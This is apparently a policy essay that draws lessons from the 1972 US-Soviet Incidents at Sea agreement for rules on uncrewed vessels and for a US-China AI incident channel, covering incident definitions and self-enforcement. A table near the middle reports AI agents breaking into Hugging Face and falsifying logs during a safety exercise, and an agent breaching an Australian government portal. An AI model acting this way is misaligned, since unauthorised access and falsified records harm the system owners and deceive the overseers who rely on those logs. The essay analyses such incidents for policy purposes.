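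A story that Captain Robert Congdon told Winkler raises a different doubt. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, Congdon, a member of the American delegation, met a young Soviet commander whose hands shook from nerves. The senior captain who was interpreting told Congdon privately that the Soviet Navy had grown very fast. It had put officers in their early thirties in charge of its new missile ships because they knew the weapons, and had passed over older men from the coastal fleet. He said some of the young captains might lack the maturity and skill for the job, and that the Soviets had invited the Americans partly to introduce some controls. Congdon was paraphrasing the remark two decades later, and Winkler treats it as one of several possible Soviet motives. But if it is roughly right, senior officers in the two navies shared a culture that some younger Soviet captains had not fully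 absorbed, and they used the agreement to impose it on them.

Winkler also suggests that the Soviet Navy had its own reasons to protect the agreement, whatever its officers thought of the Americans. It ranked low within the Soviet armed forces, and it was the only service with a direct relationship with its American counterpart.

When both sides already want restraint, a shared professional culture probably saves them much explaining. Two governments that want to avoid collisions must still agree on what counts as dangerous, and officers with similar experience can do so in a few pages of general rules. Negotiators without that experience can spell out more of the rules, as Chai recommends for the navies of China and Taiwan. Their agreement would take longer to negotiate and would fit unexpected situations less well, but it might still be possible. Shared culture seems to have made the 1972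 rules easier to draft, and to have mattered more in the reviews, where somebody had to judge individual cases.

### When nobody is on the bridge

The 1972 rules assume a captain who can see the other ship and decide how close is too close. A remotely steered uncrewed boat still has someone in that role. The operator may be a naval officer with the same training, but he sees the encounter through cameras and sensors, and he will not be aboard if the vessels collide.

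If software steers the boat, people can exercise restraint only before the encounter, when engineers decide how the boat should respond to an approaching ship and a commander approves its settings and sends it out. Even a commander with the seamanship of a 1972 captain has to use it before he knows what the boat will meet.

Some of the rules would still work well after this change. Engineers can build a boat that never shines a light at a ship's bridge or launches anything towards a ship. The instructions to keep a safe distance and approach with great caution are harder to implement because a program needs measurable criteria. The collision regulations pose the same problem because they also rely on seamanship.

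This makes the Soviet proposal for fixed distances, which the Americans rejected, look more attractive. American participants later told Winkler that it was probably benign and addressed a legitimate concern. A navy that is unsure of its young captains, or of its software, has reason to give them a fixed distance to keep. But the Americans refused partly because fixed distances would have hampered their intelligence collection, which relied on getting close to Soviet ships. A government that buys uncrewed boats for surveillance would probably raise the same objection.

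Fixed distances would also be easier to exploit when machines follow them than when people do. A frigate's crew could soon learn that an uncrewed boat always turns away at 500 yards, and could then herd it wherever they liked. A human captain would change his behaviour once he noticed.

Human judgement is not a very high standard, though. Chai recounts the Dogger Bank affair of 1904, when a nervous Russian captain, confused by fog at night, fired on British fishing boats. He sank one and killed two men, and Britain nearly went to war with Russia. Software doesn't get nervous or try to win a game of chicken. But it could still mistake a trawler for a warship, and every boat running the same program might make the same mistake.

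Software could therefore replace a fair amount of seamanship during encounters. The annual review would change more. Two admirals watching a film of an uncrewed boat cutting across a frigate's bow could agree that it came too close, but they could not tell from experience why it did. If the boat's owner blamed a faulty sensor, the other side would not know whether that was plausible. The delegations would need engineers, who would have to explain military software to a rival in enough detail to be believed. Sailors never had to do anything comparable, because a foreign officer could judge a ship's turn without knowing any of its secrets. However, a navy that accepted a complaint could correct every boat of that type with one update, which would be faster than teaching caution to a generation of captains.

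### Who would play the navies' part

An AI incident inside a company has no equivalent of a ship's captain, because no single profession both understands the event and answers for it to a government. Engineers at the AI companies are the closest equivalent to a ship's bridge watch. They would often be the first to notice that an agent had left its test environment, and engineers in both countries would understand a technical description of it. But they work for competing firms and can't speak for their governments. In the dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose, they would sit in the subgroups but not lead.

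Government testers are the next candidates. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main contact with the leading developers and has agreements to evaluate their models before release. Elmgren and Koh pair it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and runs compulsory assessments of models before deployment. On paper, the two look like natural counterparts.

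Their experience of testing differs, however. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the CAC set up its tests mainly to keep AI from disrupting China's controls on online content. Over about the past two years, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have also turned to other risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. A CAC official and a CAISI scientist might agree that a model had failed a safety test but mean different things by that.

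McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents in their original languages, looking for agreement on AI risks and governance, and reported areas of strong and moderate overlap. That overlap would help people draft shared definitions. The naval officers of 1972 had more in common, though, because they had spent years doing the same job in the same waters.

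Sheehan also finds that the Chinese officials best placed to deal with Americans often have little power at home, while the powerful ones often lack the experience or inclination to deal with foreigners. The CAC, for example, serves as the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, but as far as Sheehan knows it has not dealt much with foreign officials on technical matters. He would consider having it lead a working group on testing, but not the whole delegation. To lead the delegation, he suggests the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency that coordinates AI policy, or the foreign ministry's arms control department.

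In 1972, the Soviet Navy's delegates could judge a manoeuvre and were used to dealing with foreign sailors, and the navy could order a captain to stop. In AI policy, different bodies hold these abilities. Asia Society argues that this fragmentation can make cooperation fail even when leaders want it. Without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorise action, it says, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

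The US-China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 stalled, which is a discouraging precedent. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and the American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the meeting as a reason to send real technical experts along with senior officials. Drawing on his experience as an American diplomat, Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that earlier efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Naval officers also had grievances, but they could check them against charts.

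Researchers who meet in unofficial dialogues may have the most in common with one another. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) recounts how three Americans from policy institutes travelled to China two weeks before the May 2026 summit to discuss loss of control over AI. Such visits can build a shared vocabulary. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes such meetings as a promising way to reduce large risks and offers advice on running them well. But the participants have no operational authority, so a researcher in Shanghai who learns that an American model is misbehaving on Chinese servers can only alert someone else.

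The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) sits between researchers and the state. China created it when seeking to join the international network of government AI safety institutes. According to Sheehan, it is an association of existing organisations outside the formal government, and it is unclear whether it has any power beyond theirs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that some of its experts seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but expected it to have trouble working with the United States, partly because CAISI's future was uncertain. CAISI may be reorganised or closed, so it can't offer the continuity that the naval delegations had.

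So far, trade and finance officials have filled the gap. Bessent leads for Washington, and Sheehan thinks his most logical counterpart is He Lifeng, the Politburo member who already negotiates with him on economic issues. The two men share a profession of sorts, negotiation, and have the authority that testers lack. But an incident channel needs people who will report a failure without first seeking something in return.

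### Civilian or military hosts

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts and suggest two arrangements. In one, the State Department would lead with CAISI's support, and China's foreign ministry would work with the CAC. In the other, the CAC could lead on the Chinese side, putting the Americans in direct contact with technical staff. In both cases they want warnings to reach people who understand them without going up the political chain first. Triolo, the consultant who spoke to VOA, likewise expected the job to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

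China's habit of cutting military contacts supports Elmgren and Koh's case against military hosts, but the 1972 agreement counts somewhat against it. According to Winkler, the agreement became the only direct contact between the American and Soviet militaries as relations worsened in the 1980s, and the two navies used it to raise other concerns. Civilian lines can fail too, as the Geneva talks did. Elmgren and Koh themselves record that calls on the Washington–Beijing hotline, which is separate from the defence ministries' link, went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001.

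Involving officers also makes practical sense. If an AI system attacks a country's power grid, that country's armed forces may suspect a hostile state. A message from a foreign civilian agency saying that the attack is an accident will do little good if the officers planning a response do not receive it or do not believe it.

A military host would have drawbacks even if relations stayed good. The armed forces don't run the laboratories where most of these incidents would start, so officers would be passing on reports they could not judge. Their involvement might also make an accident at a company look like a military matter. The case for civilian hosts is therefore stronger for warnings about civilian AI systems, although it rests more on who understands the incidents than on which contacts survive a quarrel. For encounters between autonomous ships and aircraft, the armed forces own the machines,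 so it makes sense to use defence channels, as Godek and Elmgren would. The dialogue they propose would have both military and civilian subgroups for technical and cybersecurity questions.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers offer a way to combine the two. A State Department official directs the American centre, and a senior military officer on active duty is deputy director. Elmgren and Koh suggest copying this for AI, with a deputy from CAISI in place of the officer. That would bring in technical knowledge but lose the link to the armed forces. Appointing two deputies, one from CAISI and one from the military, would keep both and would not be difficult.

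## A narrow technical scope

A few pages of general rules were enough for the officers of 1972 partly because the rules covered so little. They governed conduct but did not limit either fleet's ships or weapons. In 1973, a Soviet captain who obeyed every clause could still take the same ship and missiles to the same part of the Mediterranean and follow the same American carrier as before the agreement.

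The agreement's narrow scope made cheating unattractive. Under a treaty that limits weapons, each side has a reason to hide a few forbidden missiles, because they would help in a war. A captain who points his torpedo tubes at a destroyer in peacetime gains a little intimidation at most. Neither navy could improve its position much by breaking the rules or by leaving, which helps explain why neither left. The agreement's long life is also less impressive for this reason, since keeping it never required either government to give up something it badly wanted.

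### Rules borrowed from other rules

Most of the agreement's content already existed. It obliges both navies to follow the collision regulations and adds rules for situations the regulations handle badly. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the provisions one by one, and the additions are mostly small. A ship may not hinder another that is launching or landing aircraft or taking on supplies. Ships are to avoid manoeuvring through crowded waters where an internationally recognised traffic scheme is in force, and aircraft are to show navigation lights in the dark.

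The surveillance clause requires a ship that shadows another to keep its distance and not "embarrass" it, a nautical term for hampering its movements. The negotiators accepted that the two navies would spy on each other and regulated only how their ships moved while doing it, so they never had to discuss whether spying was legitimate.

The agreement refers to the collision regulations without copying them out, so the two navies could move to a new version without amending the agreement. Maritime states adopted one in October 1972, five months after the signing in Moscow, and it took effect in 1977.

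The agreement relies on the International Code of Signals, a standard set of messages that ships send by flag, light or radio. In 1974 the U.S. and Soviet navies added a local code for their own encounters. Under the U.S. Navy instruction, a ship first sends the group YV1 to show that the next signals come from the local code. American ships may also use these signals in NATO formations and when ships from a third country are nearby, unless the risk of confusing them is too great.

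The list of forbidden acts has grown a little. The same instruction, from 2008, prohibits hazardous use of lasers and intentional interference with the other side's communications. Raynova, however, reports that the American and Russian agreement lacks the laser clause found in later agreements of this type. She probably worked from the 1972 text, while the instruction also covers an exchange of diplomatic notes from 1998. If so, the two governments added a few prohibited acts over a quarter of a century. They never extended the agreement to a larger subject.

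### What the negotiators left out

The most striking omission is submerged submarines. According to the U.S. Navy instruction, the agreement covers submarines only when they are operating on the surface. Its one provision on submerged boats requires ships to signal a warning to others nearby when submarines are exercising. Underwater collisions were a real danger, as in June 1970, when the American submarine Tautog collided with a Soviet missile submarine, K-108, in the Pacific. But a rule for underwater encounters would have required each side to reveal where its submarines were, and hidden submarines were the part of each nuclear force that the other side had least hope of destroying. It is hard to imagine either navy signing such a rule in 1972 or following it afterward.

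The negotiators referred the dispute over fixed minimum distances to a committee, which had to meet within six months and consider whether such distances were workable. Both sides could therefore sign without settling whether to adopt the Soviet proposal. The committee was useful on a different and easier subject, since the Federation of American Scientists traces the 1973 protocol on non-military ships to its first meeting.

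The agreement also applied only on the high seas, so the negotiators did not have to decide where the high seas began. In 1972 the United States recognised territorial waters of three nautical miles, and the Soviet Union claimed twelve. A belt of sea nine miles wide along the Soviet coast was therefore high seas to one party and Soviet territory to the other. Settling the width would have moved the subject from the navies to lawyers and foreign ministries. A United Nations conference that ran from 1973 to 1982 later settled it at twelve miles.

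The omissions explain some of the speed of the talks, which Smith credits to the naval staffs. On each omitted subject, at least one side had a secret to protect or a claim it would not give up, and diplomats would also have moved quickly if they had not had to negotiate these subjects. The quarrel over distances is well documented, but the reason for leaving out submarines and territorial waters is inferred from what each side stood to lose.

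### The Black Sea, 1988

The drawback of leaving out territorial waters became clear in 1988. International law gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross a country's territorial waters as long as they do nothing to threaten that country. Soviet rules from 1983 allowed foreign warships to use this right only along certain routes, none of them in the Black Sea, and the United States rejected the restriction. Aceves (1993) describes a US programme, running since the years after the Second World War, to assert navigation rights against maritime claims the United States considered excessive, including limits on innocent passage.

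In March 1986 the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron spent about two hours in Soviet territorial waters off the southern coast of Crimea. Soviet vessels confronted them, the Americans left, and the diplomatic quarrel went on for several weeks. On 12 February 1988 the same two ships returned. The Soviet frigate Bezzavetny drove into the Yorktown's side to push it towards international waters, and a smaller frigate, SKR-6, bumped the Caron. The Yorktown reported minor hull damage.

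On the high seas, this would have been a clear breach of the 1972 agreement, but the agreement did not apply inside the twelve-mile limit. The collision regulations did apply there, but they are of little use against a captain who wants to hit the other ship. The Soviet Navy also could not have solved the problem at an annual review by disciplining someone, because its frigates were enforcing a national law that Moscow meant to keep.

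The two governments then closed part of the gap with new accords and left the old one alone. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already suggested in 1987 a forum like the naval one for confrontations on land and in territorial waters. According to the U.S. Navy instruction, a joint working group wrote the draft in six meetings between October 1988 and May 1989, with the 1972 agreement as its model. The result, which the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) gives in full, deals with four kinds of conduct:

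- entering the other side's territory by accident or in distress
- using lasers in a way that could injure people or damage equipment
- hampering the other side in a zone that both have marked for special caution
- interfering with the networks through which the other side controls its forces

Even the 1989 agreement would not have covered the Yorktown, which had entered Soviet territorial waters on purpose, and it left existing navigation rights unchanged. The argument over passage ended only that September, when the American and Soviet foreign ministers issued a joint statement accepting that warships may make innocent passage through territorial waters without asking permission.

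The naval agreement survived the ramming in good part because its scope was narrow. The collision happened in waters the agreement did not cover, so neither government had to call it a breach or decide what to do about one. An agreement that covered territorial waters would have needed a rule that settled who was right off Crimea. Such an agreement might have prevented the ramming, but more probably neither government would have signed it. The narrow scope also makes the agreement's survival weaker evidence of its strength, because disputes it did not cover could hardly break it.

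### A fighter and a drone

The definitions in a narrow agreement matter as much as its rules. On 14 March 2023, for example, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the American military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia's defence ministry replied that the fighters had not touched the drone, which had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre, and that it had flown into an area Russia had closed to aircraft because of its war in Ukraine.

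Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighter's actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. He is right about the definition. Article I defines aircraft as manned military craft, heavier or lighter than air, excluding spacecraft. The Reaper was a military aircraft, but its pilot was on the ground, so the agreement did not cover it.

The rest of Shugart's claim holds, but it rests more on the agreement's general duty of caution than on any specific prohibition. Suppose the Russians had treated a crewed American patrol plane the same way. The agreement would have applied, because the encounter took place in international airspace and the provisions contain no exception for areas that one side has declared closed. Flying repeatedly across the plane's nose would be hard to reconcile with the duty to approach with great caution, and hitting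 its propeller would be impossible to reconcile with it. Jettisoning fuel would be a less clear violation. The 1972 ban on dropping hazardous objects protects ships, and although the U.S. Navy instruction now also forbids launching objects towards aircraft, it is debatable whether jettisoned fuel is an object.

The 1989 agreement has the opposite defect. It defines an aircraft as any military aircraft of the two sides' armed forces, also excluding spacecraft, and doesn't mention a crew, so it covers a Reaper. But flying dangerously close is not among the four kinds of conduct it addresses. If the Russians had jammed the radio link between the drone and its pilot, the Americans could have cited the clause on command networks, but that clause doesn't cover damage to a propeller. In March 2023, therefore, Washington had no agreement that both covered the drone and had a rule against flying dangerously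 close to it.

The drafters probably chose the word "manned" deliberately, since American forces were already flying uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft over Vietnam in 1972. The word may have been a convenient way to exclude missiles and target drones, which have no crew either. Removing it would be a small change to the text, and the 1998 exchange of notes is a precedent for making one without a new treaty. But whoever sends a drone would then have to make sure it approached others with caution and showed its lights at night. Governments may not think that worth the trouble when no crew is at risk.

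### Rules written for crews

Shugart's proposals start from rules that the United States and China already accept: a 2014 memorandum between them on encounters at sea and in the air, a 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft, and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which many navies have adopted. By his reading, the definitions in the memorandum and the Code both exclude uncrewed warships, because the usual legal definition of a warship requires a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline.

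Changing the definitions would not be enough. The 2014 memorandum's provision against shining lights at another ship's bridge does not protect a boat without one. Dazzling the boat's cameras or jamming the link to its operator would be the equivalent, and Shugart finds no guidance on either. Standard radio procedures depend on somebody listening on the usual frequencies. The provisions on avoiding mid-air collisions are ambiguous for an uncrewed aircraft and give little guidance on what two of them should do when they meet.

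Below these agreements lie the collision regulations, which apply to vessels on the high seas whether or not anyone is aboard. They still assume a crew. Every vessel must keep a lookout by sight and hearing, for example, and it isn't obvious that a camera and a program can do so in the legal sense. Shugart lists other parts that need amending:

- terminology
- lights, shapes and sound signals
- distress signals
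- the role of a vessel's master
- the responsibility of a remote operator

He suggests that the two countries agree on a way to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. Under the collision regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre as it should already shows two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day. An autonomous boat could carry the same lights, or its owner could send a warning by radio. However, while a boat can usually detect an engine failure, one whose software has misread the scene may carry on as if everything were normal.

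The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, maintains the collision regulations. Its members planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in 2026 and a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), its counterpart for air travel, has written standards for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. These standards keep a licensed pilot on the ground responsible and do not cover aircraft that fly without a pilot in control. Neither body writes rules for warships or warplanes, but military agreements borrow from both. The 1989 agreement, for instance, takes its signals for intercepting aircraft from ICAO's rules of the air.

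The 1972 negotiators could be brief because others had already written most of the rules they needed and tested them for decades on ordinary shipping. Anyone drafting an autonomous incidents agreement now would be building on rules that are still changing. The middle step of Shugart's proposal, a small change to existing agreements, suits that situation because both governments would also promise to follow current international guidance as far as practicable until the revised rules arrive. It would leave much unsettled, but it would immediately apply the 2014 memorandum's existing duties to uncrewed boats.

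The critic in UNCLOS Debate objects that an American agreement with China modelled on the Soviet one would not cover law-enforcement ships or civilian vessels such as fishing trawlers, which carry out harassment on Beijing's behalf. This objection would be stronger against an agreement that covered only military machines, because a small uncrewed boat is easier to disguise as a civilian vessel than a frigate is.

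### What counts as an AI incident

The 1972 agreement never defined an incident. It requires the two navies to exchange information about collisions, incidents that cause damage, and "other incidents at sea", which could mean almost anything. This vagueness did little harm because officers knew from the list of forbidden acts what to complain about, and a doubtful complaint took up only some time at the annual review. Vagueness does more harm on an urgent warning line, because officials who receive many trivial alerts will stop paying attention, and a missed alert leaves the other government guessing in an emergency.

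In their design for the channel, Elmgren and Koh propose strictly defining an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property. The danger must also require an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude problems that build up slowly, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

The OECD uses a much wider definition, published in 2024. It covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and other legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment, whether an AI system causes them directly or indirectly. It calls events that could plausibly lead to such harm "hazards". The European Union's AI Act has a narrower category of "serious incident", which still includes breaches of fundamental rights. A recruitment program that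 rejects women would be an incident under the OECD definition and could be a serious one under European law. Elmgren and Koh would not treat it as an emergency or as a matter for Beijing.

Elmgren and Koh's narrower definition makes sense for Washington and Beijing, which do not agree about which rights an AI system can violate. One government might see a chatbot that evades censorship as a safety failure, while the other sees it as a form of free press. The definition leaves out rights, much as the 1972 agreement left out territorial waters. The OECD's definition better suits its own purpose of helping countries collect comparable records. Elmgren and Koh still suggest drawing on the OECD's reporting framework, along with two other catalogues of AI incidents and harms, for a standard notification form.

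Even among people who want a narrow channel, the threshold is uncertain. The table checks two reported events and two hypothetical ones against Elmgren and Koh's definition and the tests that specialists suggested to VOA. Triolo suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent in either country, and Chan suggested serious physical or economic harm. Sisson addressed only what should quickly reach both leaders, and named threats to nuclear command systems and similarly critical infrastructure.

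| Event | Elmgren and Koh | Triolo | Chan | Sisson (leaders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents built with OpenAI models break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsify logs | Do not notify | Notify | Do not notify | Do not notify |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health data portal | Do not notify | Do not notify | Do not notify | Do not notify |
| An American AI system accidentally attacks a Chinese hospital's network and shuts the hospital down | Notify | Notify | Notify | Do not notify |
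| Criminals steal the weights of an advanced model and spread them online | Notify | Do not notify | Do not notify | Do not notify |

Several of these verdicts are debatable, since the specialists were talking to a journalist and did not offer legal tests. The verdict on the Hugging Face case depends on the damage being no worse than reported. An attack on a single hospital might not need the "large-scale" response in Elmgren and Koh's definition, though it would if other hospitals used the same software. Under Sisson's test, the hospital case would go to the leaders if the attack also spread to something like the power grid.

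The Australian breach is the only incident on which all four tests give the same result, which is that it would not be reported. Triolo's wording covers the United States and China, and the portal belonged to neither. China would still have good reason to want to know about the breach, because an agent that can enter an Australian government database may be able to enter a Chinese one. The 1972 agreement was also bilateral, but the Americans would have learned little about their own risk from a collision between a Soviet destroyer and an Australian ship. An AI incident in one country is more likely to point to a risk in another, because companies sell the same model in many countries.

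Elmgren and Koh give the theft of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as an example of when American officials would need to reach Chinese ones quickly. But the theft alone might not endanger life or property in the way their definition requires, because whoever holds the weights may do nothing dangerous with them for months. In the OECD's terms, the theft is a hazard. Elmgren and Koh could solve this by naming the theft of weights as a reason to notify, whatever happens next.

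That solution is close to the method of the 1972 agreement. Pointing a missile launcher at another ship breaks the agreement whether or not anyone comes to harm, so an officer can recognise a breach while it is happening. Similarly, engineers can often detect unauthorised access, which is Triolo's test, before they know what damage it has done. Chan's test depends on the consequences, and by the time a company can estimate the economic harm, the other government may already have drawn its own conclusions. The disadvantage of Triolo's test is the number of incidents it would cover. If companies run millions of agents, some will access systems without permission every day.

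A list of acts combined with a measure of urgency would handle this better than either test alone. Ordinary break-ins could go into the regular, non-emergency exchanges that Elmgren and Koh already want. The urgent line would be for reports of the theft of an advanced model's weights, an AI system that its owner can no longer stop, or any attack on systems that keep people alive. This division could fit within their three-tier framework.

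A list of AI incidents would go out of date sooner than the naval one did. Ships could endanger each other in 1998 in much the same ways as in 1972, with lasers the main new danger. But officials listing AI incidents in early 2024 would hardly have thought of several hundred agents breaking into a company together. Elmgren and Koh would leave the scope open to expansion. The navies expanded theirs one item at a time, after both sides had met and agreed that something was missing. They added merchant ships in 1973 and a few new signals the next year.

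## Enforcement by the parties themselves, without inspection

The navies also used their yearly meeting to enforce the existing rules. They had no inspectors, and neither could discipline the other's captains. A navy that believed the other had broken the agreement could collect evidence, complain, and see how the other side responded.

### From the bridge to the annual review

The U.S. Navy's 2008 instruction describes the American half of this procedure in detail. A newer edition has replaced it, but Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, describes the Navy following much the same steps during the Cold War.

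The procedure begins with the crew of the ship or aircraft involved, who film the encounter and record times, positions, courses, speeds and distances, along with any signals and whether the other side acknowledged them. The instruction describes clear video as "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation" and calls for part of the American ship in the foreground, so that viewers can judge the distance. A ship's wake is worth including because it shows how the ship has been turning. Close-ups taken for intelligence are of limited value. To prove that a Russian ship trained its guns on them, a crew needs video or a series of photographs in which the guns move.

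The unit then sends a short report up the chain of command without waiting for the full file. The chief of naval operations can use it to raise the incident with the Russian naval attaché soon afterwards. Officers must not describe this conversation as a diplomatic protest, which the government would make through diplomats. In 1980, according to Winkler, the Americans took their complaints about the USS Harlan County to the Soviet naval attaché.

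A detailed written report is due within 15 working days. It contains a chronology, the pictures, the fleet commander's evaluation and a chart reconstructing the ships' movements, and it must clear up any contradictions with the first report. The same duty applies when the Russians complain. The American units involved must account for their actions, which the fleet commander must evaluate for the chief of naval operations. Fleet commanders keep the records until they learn the results of the review covering that period.

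Each delegation knows before the meeting what the other will raise. Chai says that they work from a set agenda and that the side at fault usually accepts responsibility willingly and corrects the problem. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a Soviet pilot had violated the agreement and promising to punish him. Schoette called it "an unheard of event in the history of arms control dialogues".

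Schoette is a single witness, and the Americans could not find out whether the pilot was punished. They hardly needed to, since they could watch how Soviet pilots flew afterwards. Any punishment had to come from the offender's own navy, so the most the Americans could do was present a case good enough for a Soviet admiral to act on. The two navies kept the reviews private, so outsiders cannot say how often that worked.

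The timetable was less rigid than lawyers had feared in 1980, when Cifrino warned that the Soviets might treat a postponed review as a breach. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the 1985 review from May to November after an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, was killed in East Germany. Complaints waited an extra six months, but the agreement continued. The two navies were still holding the reviews in 2021, when they met in Moscow on 25 May, the agreement's forty-ninth anniversary, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

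### Why the victim could do the inspector's work

The 1972 agreement could be verifiable, as Chai says, without any arranged verification because the victims of a breach are there to see it. A captain can't simulate an attack on a destroyer unless the destroyer is present, and its crew can watch and photograph the maneuver. Under a treaty that limits missiles, a government can break the rules in secret and nobody suffers until there is a war, so the other government wants inspectors.

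Witnesses can still be wrong. In August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats that seems never to have happened. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) attributes the mistake to tension, bad weather and false radar returns, and says the report helped to draw the United States directly into war with North Vietnam. The 1972 procedure would not have prevented the mistake, but it would have given North Vietnam a way to dispute the report and a reason to ask for photographs.

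Visibility alone had not stopped the harassment either. Crews could see each other clearly in the 1960s, and the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *Pravda* frequently carried accusations about encounters at sea. The agreement added a list of acts that both sides had accepted as wrong, an officer to complain to, and a date by which someone had to answer. This favours Chai's explanation over Ross's, since commanders presumably had as much self-control before 1972 as after.

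Evidence also has to reach the people who make the complaint. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its units that they were underreporting incidents with the Russians, and that the incomplete picture constrained the American position at the annual consultations. The delegation can't raise a dangerous pass that a crew filmed but never reported.

### The same logic as a repeated game

Agreements of this kind can last without an outside enforcer if each side loses more from a breach than it gains. In a 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre describe the ideal rules as self-enforcing, meaning that a party that breaks them harms its own interests. Their examples come from the laws of war. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for instance, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end.

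Game theory offers a way to work out when restraint pays. In a repeated game, two players face the same choice again and again, and each can respond to what the other did before. The following example is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, since nobody has measured what harassment was worth to either navy. In each encounter, a navy can hold back or harass the other, and five quantities matter:

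- R is what each navy gets when both hold back.
- T is what a navy gets from a single breach, when it harasses the other and the other holds back.
- P is what each navy gets when both harass.
- δ (delta) is the weight a navy puts on the next encounter compared with the present one, between 0 and 1.
- q is the chance that the victim sees a breach and knows who committed it.

Suppose that a detected breach ends restraint for good. A navy that breaks the rules gains T−R at once. With probability q the other side catches it, and from then on each encounter is worth P instead of R. Because a navy gives less weight to encounters further in the future, the later losses add up to δ(R−P)/(1−δ). If nobody catches the breach, restraint continues as before. Holding back is therefore the better choice when

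δq(R−P)/(1−δ) ≥ T−R

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, a violator gains 2 now and, if detected, loses 2 in every later encounter. When δ is 0.8, the discounted later losses total 8, so q must be at least 0.25, and restraint holds even if three breaches in four go unnoticed. When δ is 0.5, the losses total only 2, so q must be 1, meaning the victim catches every breach. If δ is any lower, even perfect detection is not enough.

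The American and Soviet navies were in a good position by this measure. They expected to keep meeting, which makes δ high, and a warship's crew almost always notices a bomber overhead. Underreporting still matters because q depends on reports as well as sightings. If crews noticed nine breaches in ten but reported only a quarter of those, q would be about 0.23, just too low in the first case.

A new weapon can also raise the temptation to break a rule. Horowitz and Scharre cite submarines in the First World War. The old law on capturing merchant ships had worked for surface warships, but submarines had to surface to comply, which exposed them to attack. This made breaking the law so much more tempting that attempts to regulate submarines failed. In the illustration, raising T from 5 to 7 doubles the required q from 0.25 to 0.5 when δ is 0.8.

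Permanent punishment is the least realistic assumption. When the Soviets harassed the Harlan County, the Americans complained and went to the review rather than abandoning restraint for good. Milder punishment makes detection more important. If both sides return to restraint after two encounters of mutual harassment, q has to be about 0.69 when δ is 0.8. But under permanent punishment, a single misjudged turn, or an attack that appeared only on radar, would have ended the agreement.

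The formula also treats each navy as one person. An aggressive captain may enjoy a close pass that his admiral would never have ordered, and a complaint can help the admiral control him. The formula also leaves out apologies and explanations, although the navies spent much of each review on them. An admiral who admits a violation and promises to correct it gives the other side a reason not to retaliate.

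Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on what happens after a serious breach. India and China have agreements restricting military forces along their disputed border, and in 2020 their troops began a series of deadly clashes there. CNAS's 2024 study suggests that the agreements may have saved lives even then, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. It also finds that cooperation has since unravelled and that some Indians now see the agreements as nearly meaningless. Restraint can apparently break down one rule at a time, an outcome between the orderly complaints of the two navies and the sudden collapse in the illustration.

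### What others can see of an uncrewed system

CNAS's 2024 study considers which features of uncrewed ships and aircraft another country could check. The table groups its examples by subject.

| Subject | Other countries can often check | Other countries can't readily check |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Whether some systems are armed, and with what | Whether a system carries a nuclear weapon |
| Movement | Position, speed, altitude and the numbers in view | How many systems a state has sent to an area |
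| Conduct | Whether a system follows agreed rules in routine encounters | What it will do if somebody attacks it or comes very close |
| Identity | Markings, lights and broadcast signals, which other sensors can confirm | Which state owns it, and whether a company is running it for a state |
| Control | | Whether a person or software is steering |
| Response | | How the owner's government will react to its loss |

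Horowitz makes the same point about control, writing that the level of autonomy in a system is "not directly observable", so some uncertainty about it will always remain. A captain who watches an uncrewed boat turn across his bow can therefore see all the behaviour that the rules of the road cover, but almost nothing that explains why the boat turned. Horowitz and Scharre saw an advantage in rules about behaviour over rules about software, because other countries can see whether a boat keeps its distance without seeing its code.

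The Americans couldn't know what the Soviet pilot was thinking, or check that he was punished after his admiral apologised for him, but they could see whether dangerous passes continued. If a foreign navy promised to correct the software of its boats, the Americans could judge that promise in the same way, by watching the boats. Hidden code would make the navy's explanation at the review less convincing, but the other side could still tell whether the boats' conduct had improved.

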